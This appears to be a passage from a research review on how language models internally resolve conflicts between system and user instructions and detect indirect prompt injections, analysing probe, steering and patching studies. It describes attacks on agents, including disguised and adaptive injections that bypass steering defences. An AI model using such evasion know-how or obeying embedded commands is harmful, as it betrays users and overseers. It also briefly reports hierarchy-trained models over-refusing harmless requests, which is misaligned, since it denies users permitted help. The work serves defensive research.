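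Recognising the instructions would also help a probe. If a model always answers in English, its answer matches the system prompt when that prompt specifies English and the user requests French, and it matches the user's request when the instructions are swapped. A probe that detects only which instruction is in which position would predict every outcome, even though the model never compares the two sources.

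Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how well such surface details alone predict the outcome. Their baseline, the classifier with no access to the network, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. Balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight, so guessing the more common one doesn't raise the score. Their best internal probe reached 0.97, 17 percentage points above the baseline. When they shuffled the outcome labels, accuracy fell to about 0.50, so the probe's high score didn't come merely from being flexible enough to fit any labels.

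*Who is In Charge?* has no such baseline. Its curve may therefore show how quickly attention brings information about the two instructions to the final token. That token is normally the same template marker in every prompt, so it contains none of this information at the start. The curve would rise through the early layers even if the model settled the conflict much later.

The 17 points could also be too generous. The baseline has a separate weight for each of the 41 types of conflict, but only one shared weight for direction, meaning which way round the two instructions are. In the always-English example, the outcome depends on the combination of conflict type and direction. If half the conflicts had a built-in bias towards the first instruction of the pair and half towards the second, the shared weight would average out and the baseline would score 50%, while a lookup table of conflict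 type and direction would be perfect. A probe on the model's vectors might beat the baseline by recognising these combinations.

The signal also generalises poorly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of conflict and tested them on others. In Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 0.68 within a category and 0.50, which is chance, across categories. In gpt-oss-20b the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. A general representation that the system prompt prevails should have carried over from formatting to tone or language. These models seem to contain many signals tied to particular kinds of instruction.

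### Three probes with three best layers

Even with the same model, prompts and token, the best layer depends on how researchers calculate the probe. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared three methods on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Probe | Best layer | Relative depth | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 14 | 44% | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 63% | 0.92 |
| Mass-mean with covariance | 26 | 81% | 0.97 |

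The difference of means is the average vector when the system wins minus the average when the user wins. The mass-mean probe corrects this difference for how much the vectors vary within each group:

θ = Σ⁻¹ (μ_system − μ_user)

Here μ is a group's average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to dimensions that vary more.

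Suppose a vector has two uncorrelated numbers. The first averages +2 when the system wins and −2 when the user wins, with a standard deviation of 4. The second averages +1 when the system wins and −1 when the user wins, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means is (4, 2), which gives most weight to the noisy first number and classifies 73% of cases correctly. Dividing by the variances, 16 and 0.25, gives (0.25, 8), which puts almost all the weight on the second number and classifies 98% correctly. The two directions would have very different effects as steering vectors. If later layers responded mainly to the first number, steering along the more accurate direction would have little effect, because it barely changes that number.

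The three directions in Llama-3.1-8B were far apart. Their average absolute cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for directions on the same line, was between 0.02 and 0.30 for each pair. Probes for the same outcome can therefore have similarities near zero, which weakens a further claim in *Who is In Charge?*. *Who is In Charge?* found similarities near zero between probes for system–user conflicts and probes for conflicts between social authorities, and concluded that the two kinds of conflict occupy distinct subspaces. Zeng did use one method throughout, and the probes for the three social framings resembled one another, which is better evidence of a difference. However, those prompts also share a layout, with both instructions in the user message.

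High probe accuracy in late layers is unsurprising. The vector at the last prompt token must come to determine the first word of the answer, and in some conflicts that word shows which instruction the model followed. In one conflict, the answer must start with either "Hello" or "Greetings". In another, it must be in either JSON, which normally opens with a bracket, or plain English. In the last few layers, a probe on such items may be detecting the word the model is about to write.

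The best results from the other two models came even later. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy peaked at 0.951 at layer 19 of the last generated token, when the answer already existed. In gpt-oss-20b, it peaked at 0.930 at layer 15 of the first generated token. These results confirm that the outcome is readable, but they don't show that the decision was made before the answer began.

### Directions that change the winner

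Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". They tested both arrangements of each, with 96 prompts per arrangement. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its intelligible answers.

One logistic regression probe was trained per conflict at layer 12, and the average of the four probe directions was added to the model's vectors while it wrote. At the best strength, this raised compliance to 53.0%. The mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best on these four conflicts at the same layer, but with it compliance reached only 15.6%, and it caused refusals and repetition.

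At a somewhat lower strength, the average of the four probe directions gave 39.5% compliance, while each direction alone gave 11% to 26%, so no single probe accounted for the gain. Averaging may cancel features specific to one conflict, such as the difference between a bullet and a number, and leave what the conflicts have in common. The separate directions also serve as a control, because their weak results show that a push of that size isn't enough by itself.

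The improvement was uneven: compliance was above 65% in six of the eight arrangements, including 97% in one of the list conflicts, but stayed near zero in the other two. If all eight were weighted equally, the average would be at least 59%, not 53%. The difference can be explained only if the filter for intelligible answers removed more answers from the arrangements where steering worked, which suggests that successful steering lowered the quality of the answers.

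Some of the counted successes were also dubious. In one case, the system prompt specified present tense and the user specified past tense for an answer about how to save money. The steered model replied in the future tense that the reader would "not be able to find any practical ways" to do so. The checking program counted this as following the system prompt because it tested mainly for past-tense verbs and found few.

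This experiment shows that an edit at layer 12, with 20 layers still to process it, can change which instruction the model follows. It doesn't show that the model normally settles the conflict there. The researchers also didn't test the direction on the 37 conflicts they left out, so it may not control system authority in general.

Zeng's earlier attempt in *Who is In Charge?* also used layer 12. Models obeyed social consensus better than system messages, so Zeng tried to give the system prompt some of the same influence. Zeng took the average vector for consensus conflicts, subtracted the average for system–user conflicts and added the difference to new system–user prompts. However, the vector pushed answers in the same direction regardless of which role gave which instruction. In one test, the system prompt required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than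 two, and strong steering produced 20. When the instructions were swapped, the same steering produced 339.

Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role. The examples clearly show that the vector's effect doesn't depend on role, but an answer with 339 repetitions looks more like a breakdown than instruction following. In one word-count test, a random vector of the same length also shortened the answers at high strengths. The subtraction may be part of the cause, because the two kinds of prompt differ in layout as well as in authority.

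### Which instruction supports the first word

Probes and steering vectors don't show how the text of each instruction contributes to the answer. For that, *Who is In Charge?* used logit attribution, which splits the score of the model's predicted first word into contributions from earlier tokens. Through one attention head, token t contributes

c_t = a_t × (v_t W_O) · w_y

where a_t is the attention from the final position to token t, v_t is the content the head takes from that token, W_O is the matrix with which the head writes its output, and w_y is the direction that raises the score of the predicted word y. Summing over all heads, all layers and the tokens of each instruction gives a total C_A for the system's instruction and C_B for the user's. Zeng turned these into shares:

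S_A = C_A / (C_A + C_B)  and  S_B = C_B / (C_A + C_B)

The results compare system–user conflicts with consensus conflicts, where A is the majority's instruction.

| Condition | System–user | Social consensus |
|---|---|---|
| S_A at least as large as S_B | 6.52% | 71.01% |
| S_A and S_B have opposite signs ("conflict detection") | 25.61% | 16.42% |
| S_A positive and S_B negative ("primary win") | 10.92% | 71.74% |

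The last row must be a percentage of the detected conflicts, not of all prompts as the caption says. Whenever S_A is positive and S_B negative, S_A is also the larger, so the last row's cases also belong to the first row and can't exceed 6.52% of system–user prompts, yet the last row gives 10.92%. For consensus prompts it gives 71.74%, although only 16.42% have opposite signs. On this reading, the system's instruction won in 10.92% of the 25.61% of system–user prompts with a detected conflict, or about 2.8% of all system–user prompts, and the majority's won in about 11.8% of all consensus prompts. The contrast between system authority and consensus remains after this correction.

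The formula also gives the shares the wrong signs when the total contribution is negative. If the system's instruction contributes +1 and the user's −3, the total is −2 and the shares are −0.5 and +1.5, even though the system's text supported the predicted word and the user's text opposed it. Comparing C_A and C_B directly would avoid this.

The term "conflict detection" also overstates what opposite signs show. Two instructions can push the score of one word in different directions without any part of the network representing the contradiction. And because y is the word the model produced, a model that usually follows the user tends to produce words that the user's text supports. The low figure for the system is therefore partly another measure of the same behaviour.

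Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used the same kind of attribution to find heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the first word than the system's did. In those heads, they multiplied the content available from the system's instruction by 3.5 and from the user's by 0.25. On Geng and colleagues' simple prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system rose from 6.8% to 83.5%. Compliance was 5.4% when they edited only the heads they had not selected.

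This is stronger causal evidence than the attribution alone, but it doesn't point to a small circuit. Editing every head worked just as well (83.9%), and editing a random half reached 58.6%. The selection rule is also broad, because groups of heads in this model share the same stored content, and the method selects a whole group if any head in it favours the user. If the selected groups include most of the network's heads, the rest may have been too few to matter.

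The follow-up study gives only a hint about depth. In one example where the model wrongly answered in French, attention favoured the user's instruction, especially in later layers. Attention weights don't strictly prove causation, as *HIPO* (2026) notes about its own comparison of attention to system and user text before and after hierarchy training. The successful edit covered heads throughout the network and applied for the whole answer, so it can't show which layers were decisive.

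### Longer conversations

All of these experiments used a single exchange. In real use, many messages can separate the system prompt from a request that contradicts it, and the effect of that distance varies. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes system authority as generally weakening over several turns, but its results are mixed. On conflicting instructions, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 31.3% in single-turn tests to 23.1% in multi-turn ones, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 27.7% to 25.8%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 15.1% to 31.2%. In some of the multi-turn tests, only the earlier turns contained the contradiction, which may have made those tests easier.

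Liu and colleagues measured a role's influence by comparing the model's predictions for the first word of its answer with and without that role's text. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. In a version of Llama trained to distinguish roles, system text had more influence than user text in successful single-turn answers. In multi-turn conversations it did not, even when the answer was correct. But removing a role's text also shortens and rearranges the prompt, and the measure does not show which layers are involved.

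A model can follow a system instruction slightly less over a conversation even when the user never directly contradicts it. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, a system prompt told a small Qwen model to answer in French while the user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story. The French share of its replies fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 later. Increasing attention to the system prompt raised the share to between 0.90 and 0.96 in the last three turns, though with 32 conversations per setting the differences weren't statistically significant.

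### When a model reasons before answering

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, which changes what a depth measurement can show. Within one token, information moves only upwards through the layers. But each token the model writes is fed back in at the bottom of the network, so a conclusion from a late layer can influence early layers when the model processes the next token. Even if a probe at the last prompt token predicts how the conflict will end, the model may not have settled it yet.

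*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before carrying out the task. When Liu and colleagues tested a Qwen3-8B model trained this way, it scored 47.6% on single-turn conflicts, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary model.

Kariyappa and Suh used the written reasoning to assign each wrong answer to the earliest of their three stages of compliance that failed: identification of the relevant instructions, conflict resolution, or response realization. The leak of the access code "noragrets" was a realization failure.

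The tests covered Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user's conflicting one. A judge model that knew which instruction should take priority then read the reasoning behind each failure.

Failures generally became more common as more exchanges were inserted, and their causes changed. On rules about format and wording, Qwen's failures were mostly in conflict resolution when no exchanges were inserted, but identification failures increasingly dominated as exchanges were added. Gemma shifted the same way but failed less often. On safety rules, Qwen's failures were mainly in conflict resolution at every length, while Claude's were mainly in realization. The three models therefore don't share a single weak stage that a repair could target.

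The boundary between identification and resolution is less firm than the results make it appear. Kariyappa and Suh define reasoning that mentions both instructions but misses the contradiction as a resolution failure, but their scoring procedure counts it as an identification failure. Some of the shift in longer conversations could therefore come from models that still recalled the system's instruction but didn't notice that it conflicted with the request.

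A model can break a rule it can repeat. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, then asked them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add components. In side conversations, the models restated the briefs with 97.3% accuracy. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of proposals that stretched or broke a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. The range was 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 was the judge. Most of the violations Claude found were mild. Messages that only said "Continue" lowered adherence less than requests for improvement did, so length wasn't the main cause. These constraints came from a brief rather than from a conflict between system and user, but forgetting them can't explain the failures.

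Kariyappa and Suh found a sharper gap when the user directly contradicted the system prompt. Gemma-4-31B's system prompt included "Only respond in English" among several lines about tone, privacy and safety. At the end of the conversation, the user asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French. It kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. The system prompt stayed at the start, so the "system" scores that fall with a text's position in gpt-oss-20b don't explain the drop. When a separate message asked whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model almost always answered correctly, whatever the conversation's length. It recognised equally well that its own French reply had broken the rule.

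Every example in that test contained a conflict, so a model that always said yes would also have scored perfectly. But Kariyappa and Suh ran a related test to evaluate self-monitoring as a defence, and there Gemma detected 99.6% of conflicts over format and wording and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of compatible cases. It can therefore detect conflicts, at least when something prompts it to check. The check comes after the user's request, though, and the causal mask allows the model to work out the answer entirely at the new tokens. The model may therefore have written its French reply without ever representing the conflict.

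## Why a readable role signal may not control the action

A model that carries out a command hidden in an email may have failed to distinguish it from the user's own request, or it may have distinguished the two somewhere in its layers and carried out the command anyway. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found signs of the second failure. They trained probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection. The best layer in each model gave an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, system prompts and environments absent from the training data. When a language model rewrote injections until they succeeded, the probes still detected them, scoring 0.999 in Qwen3-8B and 0.992 in Gemma-4-31B.

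Yu and colleagues describe a similar gap in terms of depth. A probe could read source role early in Qwen-2.5-7B, but edits along the role direction changed which tool the model chose only from about layer 18. Their experiments show that a readable role signal can be nearly useless for control. The best evidence is their attacks on agents, because the difference in depth has a simpler explanation.

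### The same command to execute or to summarise

A probe that detects injections might respond only to unusual wording. Yu and colleagues wanted one that detects source role, so they used pairs of user messages that share a command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note". Each version appeared with and without quotation marks, so the marks alone couldn't reveal the role. Sixty commands and six sets of paraphrases gave 1,440 prompts per model. The probe was a logistic regression on the vector at the last input token, which they call the pre-action token.

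| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Surface features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commands | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| New paraphrases | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| Link between role and quotation marks reversed | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

The scores are AUROCs. In the third test, the quotation marks pointed to one role during training and to the other during testing, so a probe that relied on them would have failed. The last column gives the scores of a classifier that received seven features of the prompt, such as its length and punctuation count, but no internal vectors.

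Those seven features don't include the words. "Execute this request" and "Summarize this note" ask for different tasks, and the probe may have detected which task the user wanted. The new paraphrases make it unlikely that the probe relied on a single verb, but they don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the command's authority. In a real injection, the user's request is the same whether or not the email contains a command, and whether the model should follow the command depends on where it came from.

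How early a probe can read the role also depends on the source of the text, even within one model. When Yu and colleagues tested probes in Qwen-2.5-7B on new templates for tool outputs, accuracy rose from 50% at layer 0 to 100% at layer 4. For memory, where the probe had to distinguish trusted system memory from untrusted retrieved memory, accuracy was 59% at layer 4, 72% at layer 8 and 87% at layer 16, and it peaked at 95% at layer 24.

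### Swapping only the role component

To find out where the role signal affects a decision, Yu and colleagues used a different set of 100 prompt pairs. In each pair, one user message called for a weather tool ("Show me the weather in Reykjavik now.") and the other for a calculator ("Could you compute 24 plus 76?"). The system message told the model to reply with only the tool's name, so the first word of the answer showed which tool it had chosen.

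They ran the weather prompt, recorded its vector h_D at the pre-action token, and used it to change the vector h at the same layer and token of the calculator prompt. The role direction d came from the separate instruction and data prompts. It is the average vector for instructions minus the average for data, scaled to length 1. The number d · (h_D − h) is the difference between the two prompts along that direction. One patch swaps only this component, and the other swaps everything else:

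h_role = h + [d · (h_D − h)] d

h_rest = h + (h_D − h) − [d · (h_D − h)] d

Making both changes together gives h_D, the whole weather vector. The researchers measured the shift in the "weather" score minus the "calc" score, and counted a flip when this difference went from negative to positive.

| Layer | Role component: shift (flips) | The rest: shift (flips) | Whole vector: shift (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
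| 8 | 0.08 (0%) | 0.06 (0%) | 0.14 (0%) |
| 12 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.12 (0%) | 0.22 (0%) |
| 16 | 0.84 (0%) | 0.41 (0%) | 1.21 (0%) |
| 18 | 28.51 (82%) | 5.23 (4%) | 34.42 (100%) |
| 20 | 33.26 (96%) | 6.81 (6%) | 41.05 (100%) |
| 22 | 38.64 (98%) | 7.52 (7%) | 47.11 (100%) |

From layer 18 on, one direction flips nearly as many choices as the whole vector does, while all the other dimensions together flip hardly any. Those other dimensions still shift the score by 5 to 8 points, but that is seldom enough to change the choice.

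### Why the early patches fail

In layers 8 to 16, patching the whole vector doesn't flip any choices either. If replacing everything at a token leaves the choice unchanged, replacing one component is unlikely to change it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that for small changes the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Here the effects nearly add up even for large changes. At layer 18, the two parts give 28.51 + 5.23 = 33.74, compared with 34.42 for the whole vector. At layer 8, the role component already accounts for more than half of the total shift, but the total is tiny.

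The total is tiny because editing a single token in one layer is what Tanyel and Ayvaz call a partial cut, meaning later layers can still use the unedited tokens around it. After a patch at layer 8, the words "compute 24 plus 76" are still in the prompt, and attention can copy the request from there to the last token. The early zeros therefore show that the choice is not yet fixed at that token, and they would look the same if role had no effect on the choice. The layer where the jump occurs also depends on the task. When Yu and colleagues offered six tools instead of two, whole-vector patches already changed 25.6% of the choices at layer 16.

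There is a further problem with the prompts. To a first approximation, the effect of the role patch is a product of two numbers:

effect ≈ [d · (h_D − h)] × (d · w)

where w is the gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to each dimension. The effect is small if the output doesn't respond to d, but also if the two prompts hardly differ along d. A request for the weather and a request for a sum are both authorised instructions. Suppose instructions and data differ by 10 along the role direction in some early layer, and the two requests differ by 0.2. The patch then moves the vector by only 2% of the natural gap between the roles, and its failure says almost nothing about whether a full change of role would matter.

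The late success is just as puzzling if d represents only role, because the same two authorised requests must then differ a great deal along it. At layers 18 to 22, this one direction carries 81% to 83% of the whole vector's effect. The most likely explanation is that in late layers d also carries information about the coming action. After reading "Execute this request", the model is about to act on the command, whereas after "Summarize this note" it is about to write a summary. By layer 18, the vector at the last token may largely reflect that difference, and a direction that separates acting from summarising could easily overlap with one that separates one tool from another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their patch tests sensitivity along the direction, "not a role-only donor–recipient contrast", and that it doesn't establish how the unedited model uses the direction.

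Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across layers in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, a study of tool choice with no contrast between roles. They averaged a model's vectors over a few requests for each tool and subtracted one average from another to get a tool direction, then patched only the component along that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered 10% of the score gap between two tools at layer 12, 42% at layer 16 and 61% at layer 22. Patching the whole vector recovered 12%, 68% and 83% at the same layers. Yu and colleagues' whole-vector patches in the same model also became effective between layers 12 and 16, where the average shift rose from 0.4 to 14.3.

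Across five models, the tool directions accounted for 30% to 84% of the whole vector's effect in the layers where that effect was substantial. The role direction's share is at the top of this range, as we would expect if it were a good tool direction. The comparison is loose because Yu and colleagues ran their component test only on Qwen-2.5-7B and with other tools. A more direct test would be to measure the angle between the role direction and the difference between the weather and calculator vectors at each layer.

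A better experiment would keep the command the same and swap vectors between its "execute" and "summarise" versions. If the role component controls the action, the model should call the calculator in one case and write a summary in the other. The test would still need the whole-vector patch for comparison. It would also need a check that the direction doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway, a possibility that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes.

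### Edits during attacks on agents

Yu and colleagues tested attacks on agents with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent uses simulated tools in a banking, Slack, travel or workspace environment. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), an attack counts as successful if the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment meet conditions set for that attack.

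The first experiment exchanged whole vectors between pairs of Slack runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task and tool output layout, but the agent obeyed the injection in one (the hijacked run) and ignored it in the other (the resisted run). At layer 20, inserting a vector from a hijacked run raised attack success in the resisted runs to 65.4%, while inserting one from a resisted run lowered it in the hijacked runs to 15.2%. In the resisted runs, success was only 5.6% with a random direction and 7.5% with a patch at an earlier token. But the whole vector at the last token probably includes the action the agent is about to take, so this experiment provides little evidence about role.

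Their other edits need no second run:

h ← h − λ · max(0, d · h − μ) · d

Here μ is the average of d · h on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength. The edit does nothing if d · h is already below μ. Suppose μ is 2 and d · h is 5. With λ = 1, the edit returns d · h to 2. With λ = 32, the value in most of their tests, it changes d · h to 5 − 96 = −91. That is 31 times as far from the average as before, on the other side, so the edit does far more than remove a signal. If it stops an attack, that shows the output responds to a strong push in this direction, but a signal of natural size might matter much less. Even ordinary patches along an average difference can take vectors outside their usual range, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

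To compare positions, the researchers made the same edit at different tokens in 96 attack runs. This time, the direction was the average vector over hijacked training runs minus the average over resisted ones. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Edited tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
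| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The best place to read the role signal wasn't clearly the best place to edit it. In Qwen, a probe scored 0.972 at the last token of the tool output and 0.842 on the injected text, but edits worked about equally well at both. In Llama, editing the last token had an intermediate effect, lowering attack success to 44.8%. The agents still completed about 95% of their tasks when there was no attack.

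An edit to the injected text at layer 20 can affect the action only if attention in later layers copies something from those tokens. Since such edits succeed, the agent must still draw on the injected text well past the middle of the network. In the short keyword tasks of Pola and Balasubramanian, by contrast, patches on the instruction's own tokens stopped working once its content had moved to other tokens. Agents read long tool outputs and write whole tool calls, so they have more occasions to go back to the injected text.

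Single edits became much less reliable closer to the output. In the 96 Qwen runs, attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time with an edit at the last token in layer 20, and 54.2% of the time with one in layer 24. Nearly all of the increase came from longer runs.

| Runs | Number | Edit at layer 20 | Edit at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 40 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Two steps | 12 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
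| Three or more steps | 44 | 38.6% | 84.1% |

In runs of three or more steps, the injection succeeded about as often after the layer-24 edit as it did across the full set with no edit. Editing the entire tool output at layer 24 lowered the overall rate to 32.3%, and editing at both layer 20 and layer 22 lowered it to 27.1%. Yu and colleagues also found that attention to the text enclosing the tool output rose from 0.312 at layer 20 to 0.445 at layer 24. The model may therefore take in the injection again from tokens that a single edit leaves unchanged, though the researchers say the attention figures don't identify the components responsible. It is unclear why short runs don't show the same problem. The researchers tried these remedies on the same runs in which they had found the problem, so the remedies still need to be tested on new runs.

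### Role directions and outcome directions

All these successful edits used a direction fitted to attack outcomes. On 240 further Slack runs, Yu and colleagues compared this direction with the role direction from the "execute" and "summarise" prompts.

| Edit in Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Role direction, layer 20 | 33.8% |
| Random direction, layer 20 | 34.2% |
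| Outcome direction, layer 20 | 21.2% |
| Outcome direction fitted without the tested family of attacks, layer 20 | 24.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result. The attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time with no edit, 31.6% with the role direction, 32.1% with a random direction, and 19.5% with a direction fitted to hijacked and resisted runs. The role direction separates instructions from data almost perfectly in both models, but it worked no better against these attacks than a random direction.

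The role signal partly predicts whether an attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues used it, without retraining, to separate 96 hijacked AgentDojo runs from 96 resisted ones. The AUROC was near chance at layers 4 and 8, 0.817 at layer 12, 0.727 at layer 20 and 0.835 at layer 24. Layer 20 is therefore a fairly clear example of a signal that can be read but not used to control the action, at least with this edit.

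The role direction did work on simpler attacks. Editing along it at layer 24 lowered the success rate of synthetic injections in Qwen-2.5-7B from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless prompts. When the attacker tried to alter the arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient of an email, the edit lowered the success rate from 88.2% to 12.4%. Those prompts were more like the ones the researchers had used to derive the direction.

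Two details make the failure on AgentDojo less conclusive. The researchers tested the role direction there at layer 20, although it had worked on the simpler attacks at layer 24 and predicted outcomes better at that layer. The edit also changes only vectors that are above the harmless average along the role direction. If many hijacked runs were below that average, the edit would have left them unchanged, whether or not the model uses the signal. Counting the runs in which the edit changed a vector would show whether this happened.

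Other studies have found that a signal can be read accurately but still be a poor means of controlling behaviour. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model recognised hazardous cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the best steering method corrected only 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that changing features used only by a probe altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. A smaller set of features, used by both the probe and the model, affected both output and behaviour.

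An outcome direction does control the action, but it is unclear what the direction represents. It is the average difference between hijacked and resisted runs, which differ in everything that goes with obeying the attacker, including the tool the agent is about to call. Subtracting it might make the agent treat the command as data, or it might just make the agent less likely to call the attacker's tool.

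Russinovich (2026) did more to rule out the second explanation in *CounterSteer*. He also fitted directions to followed and resisted injections, but for Llama-3.1-8B he first subtracted the average for each requested action, so that the direction couldn't simply encode which action the attacker wanted. Adding the direction to the injected text raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%, and subtracting it from all tool outputs lowered success on new webpages from 21.2% to 3.8%. These results suggest that the model has a general tendency to follow embedded commands, separate from any one action, and that researchers can steer it. They don't show which depth matters, because the edits covered layers 12, 16 and 20 together.

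Russinovich's results also support the distinction between role and behaviour. Two directions cleanly separated attacks from other text but failed to steer the models. The role signal was causally linked to obeying injections in one model but not in another, so Yu and colleagues' Slack results don't show that role never matters.

### Transfer between channels

Yu and colleagues use "channel" for the setting that an untrusted text comes from, such as a synthetic tool output, the Slack environment or the agent's stored memory. A probe that seems to detect role might instead have learned to recognise the channel. To test this, they built a balanced set of 120 examples covering three channels and two roles. When they removed the channel-identifying directions from Qwen-2.5-7B's layer-20 vectors, the role probe's AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. The role direction was 81.2° from the space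 spanned by the channel directions, so only about 2% of its squared length lay in that space (cos² 81.2° ≈ 0.023).

Edits were far more specific to the channel. Editing with a direction from synthetic tool outputs lowered the success rate of attacks in those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but hardly changed it for attacks in Slack or through memory. A direction from memory lowered the success rate of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% and had little effect on the others. Even the two AgentDojo environments, Slack and the workspace, didn't share a direction. In a variant of the method, a direction from Slack left attack success in the workspace at 30.5%, compared with 31.2% with no edit, while a direction from the workspace lowered it to 20.2%.

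These results are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose a vector has three numbers for role, one each for tool outputs, Slack and memory. The first is +1 for instructions in tool outputs, −1 for data in tool outputs, and 0 for text from the other channels. The other two work the same way for their own channels. A probe trained on all three channels can add the numbers and classify every example correctly. Removing other dimensions that encode the channel wouldn't lower its accuracy. But a direction learned from tool outputs involves only the first number, so an edit along it leaves the Slack number unchanged. High accuracy on a mixture of channels therefore doesn't imply that they share one role signal. Training the probe on two channels and testing it on the third would be a stronger test of whether they do.

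The directions could also differ because the agent is about to take different actions. Within Slack and the workspace, a direction fitted without one family of attacks kept 70% to 75% of its effect on that family. But it didn't transfer to a new environment, where both the tools and the attacker's goals are different. This fits the suspicion that an outcome direction partly represents particular actions, but doesn't prove it, because the format and length of the tool outputs also change.

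### Disguised and adaptive attacks

A fixed direction also becomes much less effective when the attacker disguises the command. Yu and colleagues disguised synthetic injections in several ways and measured how far apart attacked and harmless prompts were along the direction, in units of their spread (Cohen's d). For direct commands the distance was 2.85, and the edit lowered attack success in Qwen-2.5-7B from 85.1% to 8.5%. For commands in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, the distance was 1.25 and success fell only from 62.1% to 48.5%. For commands with a concealed meaning, the distance was 0.82 and success fell from 74.2% to 62.1%. A new direction fitted to disguised attacks lowered success to 22.4% for leetspeak and 34.2% for concealed meanings, so the information was evidently still in the vectors, but partly along other directions.

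The edit didn't help against attacks adapted to the defence. In Llama-3.1-8B, these attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive and heavily disguised attacks can bypass a fixed direction. They claim that changing certain internal states changes behaviour in a few open models, but they don't claim to have found a complete circuit or a layer at which the action is determined in every model.

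For some attacks, the agent may have no internal state that predicts its action until it starts to write. Russinovich studied injections that leave the agent's choice of tool alone and change one argument, such as an amount or an address. Before generation, he couldn't read from the untrusted text or the other places he examined whether the agent would use the attacker's value. This became readable only as the agent wrote the argument. Edits to the tool output still reduced many of these attacks, but when he tried 24 wordings in each of 18 cases, at least one succeeded in 13 cases. The most effective wordings were bland corrections to a value, without the commanding tone of the injections he had derived the direction from.

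## Building the source of text into the network

The software that assembles a prompt usually knows where each piece of text came from and can pass that information to the network as an extra input, so the model doesn't have to infer the source from tags and style. Ye and colleagues, who found that style outweighs tags, conclude that a robust defence needs role boundaries that are preserved in the network's internal representation. Researchers have tried marking the role at the tags, at every input token, and again in every layer. When two of them compared these options with the same training, marking the role in every layer resisted attacks best. But this method also gave the network a larger and more frequent signal, so the result can't be attributed to depth alone.

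### Training a model to respect its tags

The simplest approach leaves the network's architecture unchanged and trains the model on conflicts between instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across messages with different roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they generally trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the user's text is a command to become a greeting bot and output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer lists the main verbs in that command, "are, output", instead of following it.

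The model's robustness was up to 63% higher in the main tests than that of a model fine-tuned only on ordinary data, and up to 34% higher on kinds of attack left out of the training. It also refused more requests in two test sets of harmless requests designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues suggested special embeddings for each level of the hierarchy as future work.

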